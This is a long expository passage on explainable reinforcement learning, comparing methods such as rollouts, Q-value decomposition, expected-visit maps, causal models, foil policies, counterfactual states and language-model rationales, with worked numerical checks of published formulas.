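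Picking the most probable state at each step may not produce the most probable path. If the first move leads to tile A 60% of the time and to tile B 40% of the time, the program continues from A. If A then leads to one of three tiles with equal probability, while B always leads to the same tile, the chosen path has a probability of 0.2 and the path through B has a probability of 0.4.

As with the plans for robot teams, it is better to simulate many rollouts, drawing each next state at random according to T, and count the results. With a thousand rollouts, the estimated risk of a trap would be 40%, give or take about three percentage points. The explanation could then be "I usually get past the traps, but I fall into one in about 4 out of 10 attempts." Rare events need more rollouts, because an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts has a 37% chance of never occurring in a thousand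 rollouts. Van der Waa and colleagues mention another option, a Markov chain, which keeps the alternatives and their probabilities, but their templates describe a single path.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make the same objection to the single path and show what probabilities can add. They changed the game Taxi so that the taxi uses fuel and has a 10% chance on each move of getting stuck in traffic, which burns fuel without moving it. In one state, the best action is to drive south, and the taxi will most likely pick up its passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7, but it also has a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. The single most probable rollout would not show this risk because it would contain no traffic.

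They also compared two states that differ only in fuel. With 10 units, the policy heads straight for the passenger and will probably finish the job by step 10, though there is still some chance of refuelling because the taxi turns towards the petrol station if it gets stuck early on. With 9 units, it refuels first and doesn't pick up the passenger until about step 18. A user who sees both forecasts learns at what fuel level the policy switches to refuelling first.

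### Where the transition model comes from

A designer may already have a transition model, as in the planning work of Khan and colleagues. Otherwise, the program can use a simulator. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose a simulator for *TalkToAgent* because it avoids retraining the agent, but they note that real applications may not have one. When there is no explicit transition model, van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning T with a separate model.

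Small errors in a learned model add up over a rollout. If the model predicts the right next state 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, a ten-step rollout is entirely correct 82% of the time and a fifty-step rollout only 36%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because after one error the model makes its next prediction from a wrong state. Running more rollouts doesn't help, since they all share the model's mistakes.

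Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, trained such a model at the same time as the policy. It is a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, that takes the present observation and an action and predicts the next observation. They use it to decide which steps of a long route are worth mentioning. For each state on the route, the program does the following:

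1. It simulates a few random actions, so that the agent wanders off.
2. It lets the policy take over and head for the target.
3. It checks whether the agent comes back through the original state.
4. It repeats this many times. The importance of the state is the share of detours that return to it.

A state with high importance is hard to avoid. Sakai and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, which takes about 20 steps. Importance was highest near the key, the door and the goal. The program reduced the route to these three points by keeping only states with above-average importance that came just before a state with below-average importance. The three points would make a better summary than a list of every state on the path, though the researchers don't put them into words.

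The method doesn't suit every environment. On a motorway, choosing the right exit matters a lot, but the method assigns this choice low importance because a car that has passed the exit can't return to it. In such cases, Sakai and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on expected reward. They also warn that a poorly trained model gives the wrong importance even if the policy is good, and that the repeated simulations become very slow when there are many states.

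All these rollouts use the agent's actual policy, so they can forecast its behaviour well. But in Sakai and colleagues' system, the policy chooses actions without using the world model. The agent could have learned to fetch the key without predicting anything about the door. "I am fetching the key because I will then open the door" is therefore a forecast made from outside the agent, despite its first-person wording. It would be closer to the agent's own expectation if the agent used the same model to plan.

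### Splitting the Q-value by reward and by time

For many agents, the Q-value is the only forecast they use, and it combines everything into one number. Several methods divide that number into parts. If the reward is a sum of K components, such as one for the goal and one for traps, then

Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ]

Here rₜ,ₖ is the reward from component k at step t, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Keeping the terms separate shows which rewards to expect and when.

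This distinguishes the safe route from the short cut in the earlier grid-world example, although both have the same Q-value.

| Route | Contribution of the goal | Contribution of traps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | +5.3, at step 6 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Short cut | +6.7, at step 2 | −1.4, at step 2 | 5.3 |

The components need meaningful names. A split that follows the grid world's reward function would not separate traps from the monster, because they share a penalty. Ruggeri and colleagues avoid this by splitting by event. If every step belongs to exactly one event, and each event k always earns the same reward rₖ, then

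Q(s, a) = Σₖ rₖ Σₕ γʰ Eₕ,ₖ(s, a)

where Eₕ,ₖ is the probability that event k happens h steps from now. This is also how they calculated the taxi's chance of running out of fuel.

The program estimates the probability of each event at a given future step without rollouts. It learns how many times to expect the event within the next step, the next two steps and so on, discounting later occurrences if γ is below 1. It then subtracts each total from the next one and undoes the discount to get the probability for a single step. Because the program predicts each horizon directly, it doesn't need a transition model. It can also learn from data in which the agent behaved differently, so it can make predictions for actions the policy would not choose.

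Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the predictions are reliable, and on average they are, with mean squared errors below 0.001. The largest errors for running out of fuel are more worrying, averaging 0.17 for actions the policy chose and 0.34 for other actions. A user who asks about an unusual state could therefore see a predicted risk of 10% when the true risk is over 40%. The probabilities for separate steps also don't show which events happen together, such as whether the taxi already has its passenger when it runs out of fuel.

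These predictions also come from outside the agent, from additional estimators trained after the policy. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, change the agent itself. The agent's network normally outputs one Q-value per action. They retrain it to output, for each action, the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later reward. The agent adds these numbers to get the Q-value and picks the action with the highest one.

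In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The discounted rewards at each step are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for down. The explanation is that both routes give the same total before discounting, but the coins come sooner and the discount factor favours earlier rewards.

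Towers and colleagues retrained agents for several Atari video games. In the three games they used to compare settings, the retrained agents did about as well as the originals, though training ran about 10% slower. The agents treat every reward as −1, 0 or 1, so in games where all rewards are positive, the expected reward at a step can be read as the agent's confidence of scoring then. In Space Invaders, one agent was highly confident of scoring 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its later predictions were spread over many steps. In Seaquest, the predictions for firing now and for waiting differed only in when the next reward would arrive, and the choice made little difference in the long run.

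This is the agent's own expectation in a fairly strict sense, because the numbers in the explanation determine the action. However, it is the retrained agent's expectation, and the original agent may have reached similar Q-values in another way. The explanation also covers only rewards, so a user who is told to expect a point in 15 steps still has to work out what will earn it.

*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) applies a similar idea to actions. Training rewards the policy for performing well and for correctly predicting its own next few actions, so a user can see a short-term plan. The plan is only a prediction, and the agent can still choose different actions, which helps it adapt to chance events.

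### Maps of expected states

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, ask which future states the agent expected to reach when it learned its Q-values. They prove that no method can always recover these states from the Q-values alone. In their example, the agent can go to either of two states, and each leads to a reward of 2. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so no method can recover the route from that value.

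This doesn't rule out rollouts, which follow the policy and show where it goes. But a rollout shows what will happen now, and the agent may have learned from something different. Yau and colleagues therefore record the information during training. Alongside each Q-value, they keep a map, H(s, a), of how often the agent should expect to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Whenever the program updates the Q-value, it also updates the map:

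H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a))

- α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.
- 1(s, a) is a map with a one for the present state and action and zeros everywhere else.
- s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there.

This is the standard rule for learning Q-values, with a count of visits in place of the reward. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, the Q-value is exactly the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by its reward. Khan and colleagues used nearly the same sum to explain planners, but their frequencies came from a complete model rather than, as here, from the agent's experience.

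The difference matters when that experience was misleading. Yau and colleagues trained an agent to play blackjack on a small, fixed set of recorded moves. Its map showed too high a chance of going over 21 after taking another card, and the agent stopped taking cards too early. A rollout with a correct model of the cards would show the true odds, but it would not explain to the developer why the agent was so cautious.

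The maps show where the agent expects to go, but not when. In Taxi, the routes to the passenger and to the destination overlap in one picture, which becomes clearer only as the taxi gets closer. The maps also take up a lot of space. Taxi's 500 states and 6 actions make 3,000 state-action pairs, and each pair needs a map with 3,000 entries, for a total of 9 million numbers. Yau and colleagues used neural networks to approximate the maps, but their proof no longer holds for the approximations, and they warn that such a map could misrepresent what an agent intends.

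They suggest mapping concepts instead of raw states. The explanation for a chess program's move could then be that it will lead to a pinned knight. With the five predicates from the grid world, a map would need only 32 entries for each action. But the map would account for the whole Q-value only if the concepts and actions determined the reward.

Even an exact map is a record that the agent never uses to choose its actions. But it shows which experiences account for the Q-value, and the Q-value determines the action. The map is therefore much better evidence of what the agent was relying on than a separate forecast is, though Yau and colleagues go too far in calling it a belief.

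### Causal chains from actions to rewards

People often explain an action by what it makes possible. For example, building supply depots in StarCraft II allows a player to have a larger army, which can destroy more enemy buildings. A list of predicted states contains all these events but doesn't show that one leads to another.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) represents these links in an action influence model, a graph whose nodes are named variables, such as the number of supply depots. Each arrow shows that one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. For example, when the agent trains soldiers, the size of its army depends on its supply depots and barracks. A person draws the arrows, and the program learns an equation for each effect from the agent's experience.

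The program explains an action by following the arrows from the variable the action changes to the variables that earn reward. It keeps only the first and last links of the chain. For example, a template could explain building a supply depot with "I am building a supply depot to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings."

Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The program calculates what each variable should be, finds the one furthest from its present value, and predicts the action that would change it. With the best of three types of equation, this was right 95% of the time in StarCraft II, 86% in CartPole and 70% to 74% in three other games. Accuracy was only 57% for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the model can't handle properly. The StarCraft II result is impressive for a choice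 among four actions, but the researchers had simplified the game to nine variables. Guessing between CartPole's two actions would be right about half the time.

These chains describe how the game works. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same team, acknowledges that they show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. An agent that built supply depots at random would get the same explanation.

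The follow-up adds a surrogate, a small decision tree trained to imitate the policy, and keeps only the conditions that appear in both the tree and the causal chain. In one example, the tree's conditions for an action are that the agent has four army units and one barracks. The barracks are not on the causal chain for that action, so the explanation mentions only the army units and the goal. This removes irrelevant details, but it could also hide a flaw that a developer would want to know about, such as the agent responding to the number of barracks for no good reason.

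It also adds a network that predicts which later action the current one will make possible. The idea came from 240 explanations of StarCraft II agents written by 30 people. The explanations often mentioned a future action, for example that the agent wants barracks so that it can then train soldiers. The network brings the explanation closer to the agent's behaviour because it learns from sequences of the agent's actions, but the purpose still comes from the graph that a person drew.

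In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) let the program find the arrows between variables itself. For example, it draws an arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money only if the number of workers still helps to predict the money when every other variable is known. A neural network then learns how strongly each link matters under each action, and the program ignores weak links. To explain an action, the program simulates the most likely future and highlights every chain of links that ends in a reward. Like van der Waa and colleagues' path, these chains never include unlikely accidents.

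In a test environment with misleading correlations, this method identified 99.3% of the causal links correctly. Analysing each action separately achieved 97.0%, and using the neural network without first looking for causal links achieved 90.0%. In a StarCraft II task about producing soldiers, skipping the search for causal links led to chains in which supply depots simply grew in number over time.

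The full method's graph for this task correctly showed that barracks require a supply depot and that soldiers come from barracks, but it had no arrow from workers to money, although any experienced player knows that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues say the arrow was missing because the agent had not tried building enough workers.

Whether the missing arrow reveals anything about the agent depends on how the researchers used the causal model. In Lunar Lander, they fitted one to 150,000 steps from a policy they had already trained, so its chains are forecasts that played no part in the policy's training. In the soldier task, the policy trained in simulations produced by the causal model, where extra workers probably earned nothing. If so, the same link would be missing from both the explanation and the agent's training. The policy is still a separate network that doesn't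 follow the chains when it acts. Testing whether the missing arrow affected its choices would mean adding the arrow, retraining the agent and seeing whether it builds more workers.

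## Comparing the agent's choice with the alternative the user has in mind

When a user asks the grid-world agent "Why didn't you go right?", the user may want to know what would have happened if it had. The agent could then answer, "The monster would have caught me." Or the user may want to know what would have had to be different for the agent to go right, and a suitable answer would be "I would have gone right if the monster had not been there."

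Both answers mention the monster, but one can be true while the other is false. Suppose the agent never learned to respond to the monster and goes up out of habit. Going right would still have ended badly, so the answer about consequences is correct. But removing the monster would not change the agent's choice, so the other answer is wrong. The two readings also need different methods. A program finds out what would have happened by simulating the alternative. It finds out what would have had to be different by looking for another state in which the agent makes the other choice, as Hayes and Shah's system does by searching the log for nearby states.

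### Building a policy for the user's route

Someone who asks why the agent doesn't go right until it hits a wall and then up has described a route but left much of it open. The question doesn't cover what to do about a trap on the way, for example. Van der Waa and colleagues fill such gaps with the agent's own action values. They build a foil policy, a version of the agent's policy that favours the actions in the question, from the sum

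Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the action values that the agent learned. Q_I adds value to the actions the user asked about, and the program learns it in simulation by paying a bonus for each of them. In the example, Right earns the bonus until there is a wall on the right, and Up earns it from then on. The foil policy picks actions from Q_f in the same way as the agent picks them from Q_t. The bonus is

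R_I(s, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) · w · [R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)] · (1 + ε), with w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

- a_f is the action the user asked about, and a_t is the agent's own choice.
- d is the distance between s and the state in which the user asked the question.
- σ sets how far from that state the user's wishes still count.
- ε is a positive number that sets how strongly the foil policy prefers a_f.
- γ_f is the discount factor for the bonuses. When it is low, the foil policy considers only the next bonus. When it is close to 1, the foil policy may take some other action first if this leads to more bonuses later.

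With σ = 3, the weight w is 1 at the start, 0.37 at a distance of 3 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 9. At that distance the bonus has practically disappeared and the foil policy behaves like the agent again. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore recommend simulating at least n = 3σ steps. This rule assumes that every step takes the agent about one unit further from its starting tile. If the agent circles near that tile, the bonus never fades.

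### How large the bonus has to be

Van der Waa and colleagues don't report any runs of the foil policy, and a check with invented numbers suggests that the published formula would not work. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for going up and 2 for going right, because there is forest on the right. Q_t is 5.3 for Up and 0.3 for Right, a gap of 5. The two discount factors are equal, ε is 0.1, and the agent is on its starting tile, so w is 1. The table counts only the bonus for the present move.

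| Bonus for Right | Amount | Q_f for Right | Q_f for Up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula: (−2 + 1) × 1.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 5.3 | Up |
| Same formula with the sign reversed | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.3 | Up |
| Gap between the Q-values × 1.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 | Right |

The published formula turns the bonus into a penalty whenever the user's action costs more than the agent's. Reversing the sign makes up for the cost of the forest tile, but most of the gap comes from what happens later. On open floor, where every step costs the same, both versions give a bonus of zero. To change the agent's choice, the bonus has to exceed the whole gap:

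R_I > Q_t(s, a_t) − Q_t(s, a_f)

This follows from van der Waa and colleagues' requirement that the queried action end up with a higher value than the agent's choice. The formula may contain a misprint, with R where Q should be and the two terms in the wrong order.

Even a bonus of the right size soon becomes too small, because the program multiplies it by w. One tile from the start, w is 0.89 and the bonus falls from 5.5 to 4.9. If the gap is still 5, the agent takes a single step to the right and then turns up. In general, the bonus is large enough only while

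d < σ √ln(1 + ε)

which is about 0.31σ for ε = 0.1. To keep the agent going right at a distance of three tiles, the developer would have to raise ε above 1.7 or σ above 9.7. With the larger σ, the rule for n would require about 30 simulated steps, more than any sensible route across a ten-by-ten board.

The foil discount factor has problems at both ends of its range. Van der Waa and colleagues write that γ_f = 0 forces the agent to perform the queried action near the start, but in the formula this value makes the bonus zero. With γ_f close to 1, the agent may collect more reward by shuttling between the starting tile and the next one, because the bonus for going right is largest there. If the gap is 5 everywhere, ten moves of shuttling yield 27.5 in bonuses, while walking straight to the right yields about 17. A developer using this method would have to rule out such loops, for example by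 giving the bonus only once per tile.

### Bending the policy or forcing the action

Making the agent follow the user's instructions exactly would avoid these calculations, but Van der Waa and colleagues give two reasons for adjusting the policy instead. First, the agent can take an action the user didn't mention if this serves the request better in the long run, such as stepping around a trap to continue right. Second, the simulation shows behaviour the agent might plausibly produce, since the agent still chooses actions in its usual way.

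But if the user's route leads straight into a trap, the user needs to know that. A foil policy that detours around the trap would reach the goal and make the user's suggestion look safe. It would be better to simulate the literal route first, then tell the user about any change the program makes to it.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, force a single action. Their system, COViz, explains a simulated car on a motorway that can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing. At each moment of a recorded drive, the program does the following:

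1. It saves the state and makes the car take the alternative action.
2. It lets the policy drive for another seven steps.
3. It returns to the saved state and continues with the action the car really chose.

The user then watches a video in which a red rectangle representing the alternative starts at the car's position and moves away from it. By default, the alternative is the action with the second-highest Q-value, which may not be the one the user has in mind. Amitai and colleagues mention letting users choose the action but leave this for future work.

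COViz can also pick out the moments most worth showing. It compares the values of the states that the two drives reach after the seven steps:

importance = |V(end of the real drive) − V(end of the alternative drive)|

Amitai and colleagues also tried picking moments with a large gap between the Q-values of different actions, but the two drives then looked almost identical, because the agent has a strong incentive to correct the forced action as soon as it regains control. They acknowledge that a single deviation often makes little difference and suggest forcing a sequence of actions. Van der Waa and colleagues' σ is meant to serve the same purpose by keeping the agent on the user's route long enough for the consequences to show.

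Users may also want to compare the agent with something broader than a route. With TalkToAgent, the system by Kim and colleagues, they can compare it with a single action, a description such as more cautious control, or a different controller, which a language model writes as code.

### Solving the problem again with the user's choice fixed

If a program has a complete model of the problem, it can hold the user's choice fixed and find the best way to do everything else. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does this for agents that have to follow norms. (The paper uses the word "policies" for these norms, not for the policy of a reinforcement learning agent.) Its example is a program that schedules hospital nurses under 20 norms, 18 of them about the preferences of individual nurses, and looks for the schedule with the lowest total penalty.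 Ignoring a preference adds 3 points to the penalty. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds 7.

Suppose a manager asks why Zelda has 3 February off:

1. The manager enters the question in a form.
2. The program turns it into a constraint, that Zelda must not have that day off.
3. It searches for the best schedule that satisfies the constraint.
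4. It reads off the penalties in the new schedule.
5. It inserts the text attached to each broken norm into a template.

The explanation is that every possible schedule without this day off would violate the norm that Zelda's days off should start on a Saturday. This procedure needs no bonus, and it tests the manager's suggestion fairly because the rest of the schedule can adapt to it. However, it lists every penalty in the new schedule, including any that the original schedule also incurred. That makes no difference here because the original schedule violates no norms, but in a busier hospital the list could include violations unrelated to the question.

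The wording can also be stronger than the evidence. When the manager asks why Howard is not on the day shift on 8 February, the program stops searching after five seconds without a new result and uses the latest schedule it has found. In that schedule another nurse, Yanni, has to work a night shift against her wishes. The explanation still begins with the claim that "all possible schedules" would violate norms, although the program hasn't checked them all. It ends with a note that other schedules may violate different norms, but leaves out that one of them might violate none. It would be accurate to say that the best schedule the program could find violates this norm.

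### Comparing the two routes

After simulating both routes, the program has to find the differences between them. Suppose the agent is again on tile (9, 5) of the ten-by-ten board, with the goal at (10, 10), a forest on (9, 7) and a trap on (8, 8). The agent goes up five times and then right, and the user asks why it doesn't go right to the wall and then up.

| Move | Agent's route | User's route |
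|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing nearby | Nothing nearby |
| 2 | Next to forest; enters the forest | Next to wall |
| 3 | In forest | Next to wall |
| 4 | Next to forest and trap | Next to wall and forest |
| 5 | Nothing nearby | Next to wall |
| 6 | Next to wall; reaches the goal | Next to wall; reaches the goal |

Van der Waa and colleagues treat each route as a set, the Path of the previous section, whose members are pairs of a concept state and an outcome. They propose two ways of comparing the sets:

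- Relative complement, Path(agent) \ Path(user): the pairs that occur only on the agent's route. Here these are moves 2, 3 and 4 in the agent's column.
- Symmetric difference, Path(agent) △ Path(user): the pairs that occur on only one of the routes, whichever it is. This adds being next to the wall with no outcome, and being next to both the wall and the forest.

Both routes reach the goal, so the explanation rightly omits that outcome. The remaining differences show that the user's route is better, because it is equally long and avoids the forest. A contrastive explanation can therefore expose a poor choice by the agent, which Khan and colleagues' method for planners cannot do.

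However, the relative complement can omit the main reason for the agent's choice, which is a serious gap. In the original example, the agent avoids the user's route because the monster would catch it there. This happens only on the user's route, so the relative complement leaves it out. Swapping the two sets would bring it back, and van der Waa and colleagues did vary which policy they treated as the fact in the example explanations for their user study. The symmetric difference is a safer default because it includes the consequences unique to either route.

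Comparing pairs also produces false differences. Both routes pass next to the forest, but the agent is next to the wall at the same time on only one of them, so the pairs don't match. A template that listed the symmetric difference would present "next to the forest" as a difference between the routes. Comparing the predicates and outcomes one at a time solves this. The only differences left are that the agent's route goes into the forest and passes next to a trap.

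Either way, a set doesn't record order, frequency or probability. The agent spends one move next to the wall on its own route and five on the user's, but this difference is lost when the program compares single predicates. That hardly matters for a wall, but forest would also cancel out if one route crossed a single forest tile and the other crossed ten. A trap with a 5% risk on one route and a 40% risk on the other would be missing from both sets, because each set comes from the most probable path.

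A program could instead simulate each policy many times and subtract the average counts. The explanation might then be "My route crosses one forest tile and yours crosses ten" or "I would fall into a trap in 8 out of 20 attempts on your route, compared with 1 out of 20 on mine." These sentences are no harder to read than van der Waa and colleagues' templates. COViz's video also preserves order and timing, but the viewer has to spot the differences.

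Yau and colleagues compare two individual actions by subtracting one action's map of expected visits from the other's, which shows which states the agent expects to visit more often after one action than after the other. For the taxi game, they show the two maps, the differences in each direction and the overlap, which is the smaller of the two counts in each state. In one case, the best and second-best actions led to separate routes that were equally good. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. They rescale the maps to between 0 and 1 before comparing them, so the pictures don't show the expected number of visits.

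According to Saulières, six works compare the agent's sequence of states and actions with an alternative sequence. Most compare the rewards, and one compares types of risk. Saulières names only two that take the alternative from the user's question, one of them by van der Waa and colleagues. In others, an algorithm searches for the alternative, so the user may get a detailed comparison with a sequence they never had in mind.

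### Allowing for luck

If a program simulates two routes separately, the results can differ because of luck as well as the agent's choices. Averaging over many rollouts removes most of the effect of luck from a forecast, but it doesn't help a user who asks about something that has already happened.

Suppose the monster steps left or right with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent went up, the monster happened to step left, and the user asks whether the monster would have caught the agent if it had gone right. New simulations of going right give a 50% chance of capture. But if the monster would have stepped left anyway, the agent would have been safe. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review by Gajcin and Dusparic, places interventions and counterfactuals on different rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation.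 The simulations estimate the effect of an intervention, which is how the result changes if the action changes. Working out what would have happened in this particular case, with everything else as it was, requires a counterfactual.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, build models that can answer the second type of question. They write each transition as

s′ = f(s, a, u)

where u stands for all the randomness in the environment. An ordinary transition model draws a new u for every simulation. Their model looks at what really happened and predicts the result of a different action under the same u. They train it on pairs of transitions that share the same randomness. When such pairs are unavailable, they use an ordinary model that generates the next state from random noise, work out which noise would have produced the observed result, and run the model again with that noise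 and a different action. Their aim is to train agents, since holding luck fixed makes it easier to tell whether an action was any good, but the same calculation would suit a user's question about the past.

Several versions of f can match the same observed frequencies, which is a bigger problem for explanations than for training. In one version, a coin toss decides whether the monster steps left or right, regardless of what the agent does. In another, heads sends the monster left if the agent goes up and right if the agent goes right, and tails does the reverse. The monster steps left half the time in both, so recorded attempts can't show which version is right. But if the agent goes up and the monster steps left, going right would have been safe under the first version, while under the second the monster would have caught the agent. *Look Back* shows that its training method works with any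 version that fits the data, but an explanation based on one of these versions could mislead the user about what would have happened.

The ordinary forecast is usually the better basis for explaining why the agent chose as it did. The agent couldn't have known which way the monster would step, so a 50% risk was a good reason to stay away even if the danger never materialised.

### What would have had to be different

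Under the other reading of "why not", the user wants to know how the state would have to differ for the agent to choose the alternative. STACHE and RACCER answer this with counterfactual explanations, which change the state instead of the action. For agents that play from images, the changed state can be a picture. For a Space Invaders agent that moves right in the real state, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), by Olson, Neal and colleagues, shows a slightly different picture of the game in which the agent would shoot.

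A changed state answers the user's question only if the policy chooses the other action there. In their review, Gajcin and Dusparic call this validity and list it first among seven desirable properties. The tree-search version of RACCER (Gajcin and colleagues) checks validity directly by discarding states that don't lead to the target action. Methods that generate pictures don't guarantee validity.

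Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, measured how often generated pictures pass this test. They sorted recorded game states by the action the agent chose and trained a network to turn a picture from one group into a picture from another, as image software turns horses into zebras. In one example, Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, and the generated picture shows that it would have if a ghost hadn't been there.

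When Huber and colleagues fed the generated pictures back to the agents, the agents chose the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for Olson and colleagues' earlier method. These agents have five or six possible actions, so both methods generally do as well as or better than chance, but even the better one often misleads the user. One likely reason is that the generator's feedback during training comes from a second network that learns to predict the agent's choice, rather than from the agent itself. The test may also have caused some failures. The agents normally see the last four frames of the game, but Huber and colleagues gave them the same generated frame four times, so nothing appeared to move.

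A system that generates pictures could run this check before showing one to a user, and generate another if the agent chooses the wrong action. The check takes a single query to the policy.

### Running a world model backwards

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate the changed state with a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it. They build on DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a transition model from images and trains its policy in simulations from that model.

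The reverse model learns from the same recorded experiences as the ordinary model, but the program first removes the rewards and the signals that mark the end of an attempt, reverses the order in time, and pairs each image with the action that came just before it. The reverse model's main training objective is to reconstruct the earlier image.

To explain why the agent didn't take the action the user wanted, the system works in three steps:

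1. The ordinary model predicts the state that the user's action would have led to.
2. The reverse model takes this state and the user's action and predicts what came before.
3. A decoder turns the prediction into an image, which the user compares with the real situation.

Singh and colleagues tested this on an agent that makes coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a 15 × 15 grid. They trained it in a kitchen that never changed and then removed, moved or blocked an object. If the agent goes wrong because the stove is missing, for example, the generated image can show the stove where it was during training. The system doesn't put the difference into words. A program could do so by applying the same predicates to both images and listing those whose values differ, if its classifiers also work on generated images.

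Singh and colleagues describe the result as the state in which the agent would have chosen the user's action, but they don't report feeding the image back to the policy to find out. Nothing in the training objective requires it to be true. The data do provide some support, since the reverse model learns from what the agent did. If it learns perfectly, the probability it gives to a previous state s is proportional to three factors:

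P(s | s′, a) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) · β(a | s) · D(s)

Here T is the transition model, β(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s during the recorded training, and D(s) is how often it was in that state. The factor β favours states in which the agent chose the action. But the recordings include early training, when the agent behaved differently, and a common state can outweigh a rarer one in which the agent chose the action more consistently. Huber and colleagues' test would show whether the agent chooses the action when given a particular image. However, DreamerV3 also keeps a memory of earlier images, so the test would have to supply a plausible history.

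The formula also shows a problem with how the system queries the reverse model. The predicted next state in step 1 comes from the real state, so the real state is a correct answer in step 2. The reverse model returns something else only if the real state is rare or absent in the training data, which makes D(s) very small. This was the case in the coffee experiment because Singh and colleagues deliberately trained agents that had never seen a changed kitchen. An agent trained in many different kitchens would have seen states like the real one, and its reverse model might return the scene the user is looking at. The method is therefore best suited to showing how a situation differs from what the agent is used to. That is useful when a robot stops working after somebody rearranges a room, but it is a narrower question than why the agent chose one action over another.

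Sometimes the difference that matters is in the agent's reward function rather than the state. Gajcin and Dusparic's review gives the example of an agent that crosses ice on the way to a lock, although stepping on ice carries a small chance of a large penalty. A user who asks why it didn't go around could remove the ice in a simulation, and the agent would presumably still take the shortest route. The useful answer is that the agent puts speed before safety and would have needed a different reward function to go around. None of the methods that alter the state can give this answer. A developer could test this explanation by raising the penalty for the ice, retraining the agent and seeing whether it takes the longer way.

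## Language models that write explanations from observed behaviour

Most of the systems described so far fill in templates, so they can only produce sentences that a developer planned. A neural network that generates text can write "I moved left because the next log won't reach me in time" even if nobody has defined a predicate for late logs. But it can also write this when the agent moved left for some other reason, or when there is no log.

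### Rationales that sound human

*Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. It tested the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river full of floating logs. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a retrospective on the project, reports that the researchers collected 225 explained moves from 12 players and wrote a grammar to generate similar sentences.

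*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced these artificial sentences with real speech. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could explain it aloud. Together they explained more than 2,000 moves. A neural network of the kind used for machine translation then learned to turn the game state and the latest move into an explanation.

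The researchers trained two versions. The focused-view version receives only a 7 × 7 window around the frog, which is all their reinforcement learning agent needed to play well. The complete-view version receives the whole board. Of 65 people who compared the two, 48 said the complete-view explanations gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the focused-view ones. But the complete-view explanations can mention logs and cars outside the agent's window, which could not have been reasons for its moves.

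The ratings also don't show whether the explanations were true of an agent, because all the moves participants saw came from human players. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales need not reveal how an agent decides. They present the rationales as a fast, accessible way to communicate, and suggest adding other methods when users need a deeper explanation.

Their work illustrates the difference between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and faithfulness, how true it is of the agent. Suppose an agent jumps left whenever it has one life remaining. A network trained on human explanations would give a reason a person might have had for jumping left, such as avoiding a truck. The text depends on the agent only through the state and the chosen move, so more training on human speech would make it more plausible without making it more faithful.

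### Adding a decision tree to the prompt

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, give a language model more evidence about the agent. Their main test is a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, some of whom are under the rubble. The method has four steps:

1. Train a decision tree as a surrogate for the policy.
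2. Follow the tree from its root to a leaf for the state in question, and record every test along the way.
3. Turn this path into text with a template.
4. Give a language model a prompt with a description of the game, a note on what the path means, some sample explanations, and the path and action to explain.

If a tree is trained only on the agent's own games, one small mistake can take it into a state the agent never visits, where it has no example to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an algorithm called DAgger, which lets the tree play, adds the states it reaches to the training data with the action the agent would take in each, and trains the tree again. They describe their method as relying only on observed states and actions, but this step requires running the agent on new states, so a log of past games would not be enough.

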